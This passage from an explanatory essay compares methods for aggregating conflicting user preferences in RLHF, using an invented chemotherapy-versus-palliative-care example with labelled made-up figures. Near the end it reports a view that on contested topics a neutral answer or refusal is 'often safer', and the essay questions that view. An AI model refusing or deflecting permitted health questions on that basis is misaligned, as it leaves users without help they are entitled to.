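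These figures depend on how well the weights describe people. The weights predicted 74.5 per cent of new choices between chatbot answers but only 60.1 per cent in the Moral Machine, so the 41.8 per cent loss there is weak evidence about real people's welfare. The size of the weights is also hard to interpret, because somebody who chooses consistently gets larger weights than somebody who wavers, and so counts for more in the total, even if both care equally.

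Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if raters always choose what they prefer and all questions draw on the same mix of raters, ordinary RLHF has the same average effects as a random dictatorship, so raters gain nothing by lying. This seems to contradict earlier evidence that raters can manipulate RLHF, but the result applies to a chatbot that gives each answer at its fitted percentage. In the earlier examples, training selected the output with the highest score, so a small lie could change the answer completely.

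### What the extra dimensions cost

| Method | Data it needs | What it produces | Structure it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise calibration | Several people's choices on each pair | A few weighted reward models | A few consistent rankings can stand for everybody |
| Ranking compression | A full ranking from each user | *k* rankings | Everybody ranks the same list |
| Population-proportional alignment | The split on each pair | One chatbot that varies its answers | Only first choices matter |
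| Impact vectors | Dozens of choices from each identified person | One chatbot | Value is a weighted sum of fixed features |

Companies can collect less data by pooling everybody's choices, as pairwise calibration and population-proportional alignment do, but then they can't tell which answers people like best. To find out, they need more data from each user. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* notes that methods with a separate model for each user sometimes have to make strong assumptions about users' hidden coordinates to be feasible. Those methods then impose low-dimensional structure because data are scarce, whether or not it fits users' preferences.

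Keeping several reward models also postpones the choice between them. A company that has one model each for Alice, Bob and Carol but needs a single default could let the models vote, but their votes would form the same majority cycle as before. Drawing a model at random avoids the cycle but, like Nash learning's mixtures, can give different answers to the same question. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* recommends such variety for stories and images, where it is welcome, but it's hard to justify giving different answers to two patients with the same illness.

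When the weights depend on how many people hold each view, groups also have a reason to exaggerate or to recruit more raters. In an earlier version of the impact paper, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) judge that misreporting isn't yet a major issue for chatbots but expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie about one's preferences, but groups still have a reason to recruit raters.

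Most of these drawbacks, though not the need for data, disappear when users don't have to share one decision, because they then don't need a vote or a lottery. A user who lies about their tastes mostly gets worse answers, although a coordinated group might still distort what the system learns about everyone else.

Personalisation also leaves people with less common ground, because they get different answers. For example, two sisters discussing their father's treatment may find that the same chatbot gave them opposite advice and emphasised different considerations. Halpern and colleagues mention echo chambers as one reason to prefer a small set of reward models to a separate one for each user. None of the experiments on the four methods measured this effect, so its size is unknown.

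### A default answer about cancer treatment

Suppose somebody tells a chatbot that their elderly father has advanced cancer and asks whether he should have another round of chemotherapy. The company that runs the chatbot knows nothing else about the user and is considering three defaults: recommend chemotherapy, recommend palliative care (which aims at comfort), or set out the case for each. All three would give the same survival figures, but people disagree about how to weigh extra time against comfort.

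Doctors disagree about questions like this. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same recommendation. They also put each dilemma to 12 language models, ten times per model. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the dilemmas, and models were no less consistent where physicians were more divided. So even if a company doesn't deliberately choose a default, its model will probably have one and apply it to every patient.

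The study didn't survey patients, and its design excluded a third option, so it can't show how many people would want a balanced answer. The following numbers are invented.

| Ranking, best first | Users out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Chemotherapy, palliative, balanced | 30 |
| Chemotherapy, balanced, palliative | 10 |
| Balanced, chemotherapy, palliative | 25 |
| Palliative, chemotherapy, balanced | 25 |
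| Palliative, balanced, chemotherapy | 10 |

The obvious axis runs from chemotherapy to palliative care, with the balanced answer in the middle. If the company asks only for first choices, 40 users are at one end and 35 at the other, so the median is the balanced answer. But 55 users like that answer least, because they came for a recommendation, and users prefer each of the other answers to it by 65 to 35. The company would have seen the mistake if it had asked for full rankings, since only 45 users' rankings fit this axis. An axis with chemotherapy in the middle fits 90 and has chemotherapy as its median, although it's hard to say what that axis would mean.

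A single reward also favours chemotherapy, which has the highest Borda score. If the chatbot starts by giving the three answers equally often and training is strong (β = 10), it recommends chemotherapy about 98 per cent of the time. With a set of three chatbots, weighted by first choices, one could instead be picked at random to answer, or each user could choose.

| Method | Answer | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
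|---|---|---|---|
| Median on the obvious axis | Balanced | 25 | 55 |
| Single reward | Almost always chemotherapy | About 40 | About 10 |
| Proportional set, at random | 40% chemotherapy, 25% balanced, 35% palliative | 34.5 on average | 30 on average |
| Proportional set, users choose | Each user's favourite | 100 | 0 |

When the company draws answers at random, the proportional set does worse than the single reward on both counts. It does give the 35 users who want palliative care recommended a chance of getting that answer, which they almost never get under the single reward. But other families' better draws do not help a family that gets its last choice.

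How the methods compare depends on these numbers. If everyone who wanted a recommendation had ranked the balanced answer second, the median and the single reward would both have chosen it, and no user would have received their last choice. The lottery would then have given about 37 users their last choice.

Halpern and colleagues themselves say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's views. In the invented population, most users would like that response least. A company also can't assume that an existing method handles health questions well. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions that involve people's values, reports that current alignment techniques may represent the range of views poorly. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) report that techniques designed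 for pluralism often fall short on health too, and that they got better results on seven models by simulating several perspectives.

Letting users choose looks best in the table, but the result depends on how they choose. Showing all three answers at once would amount to giving the balanced answer. Asking users which recommendation they want would let a frightened family pick the one it hoped to hear. The chatbot could instead ask the family whether it wants a recommendation and what the father cares about most, then answer accordingly. One family's treatment decision doesn't bind any other family, so all 100 users need to share only the opening question and the survival figures.
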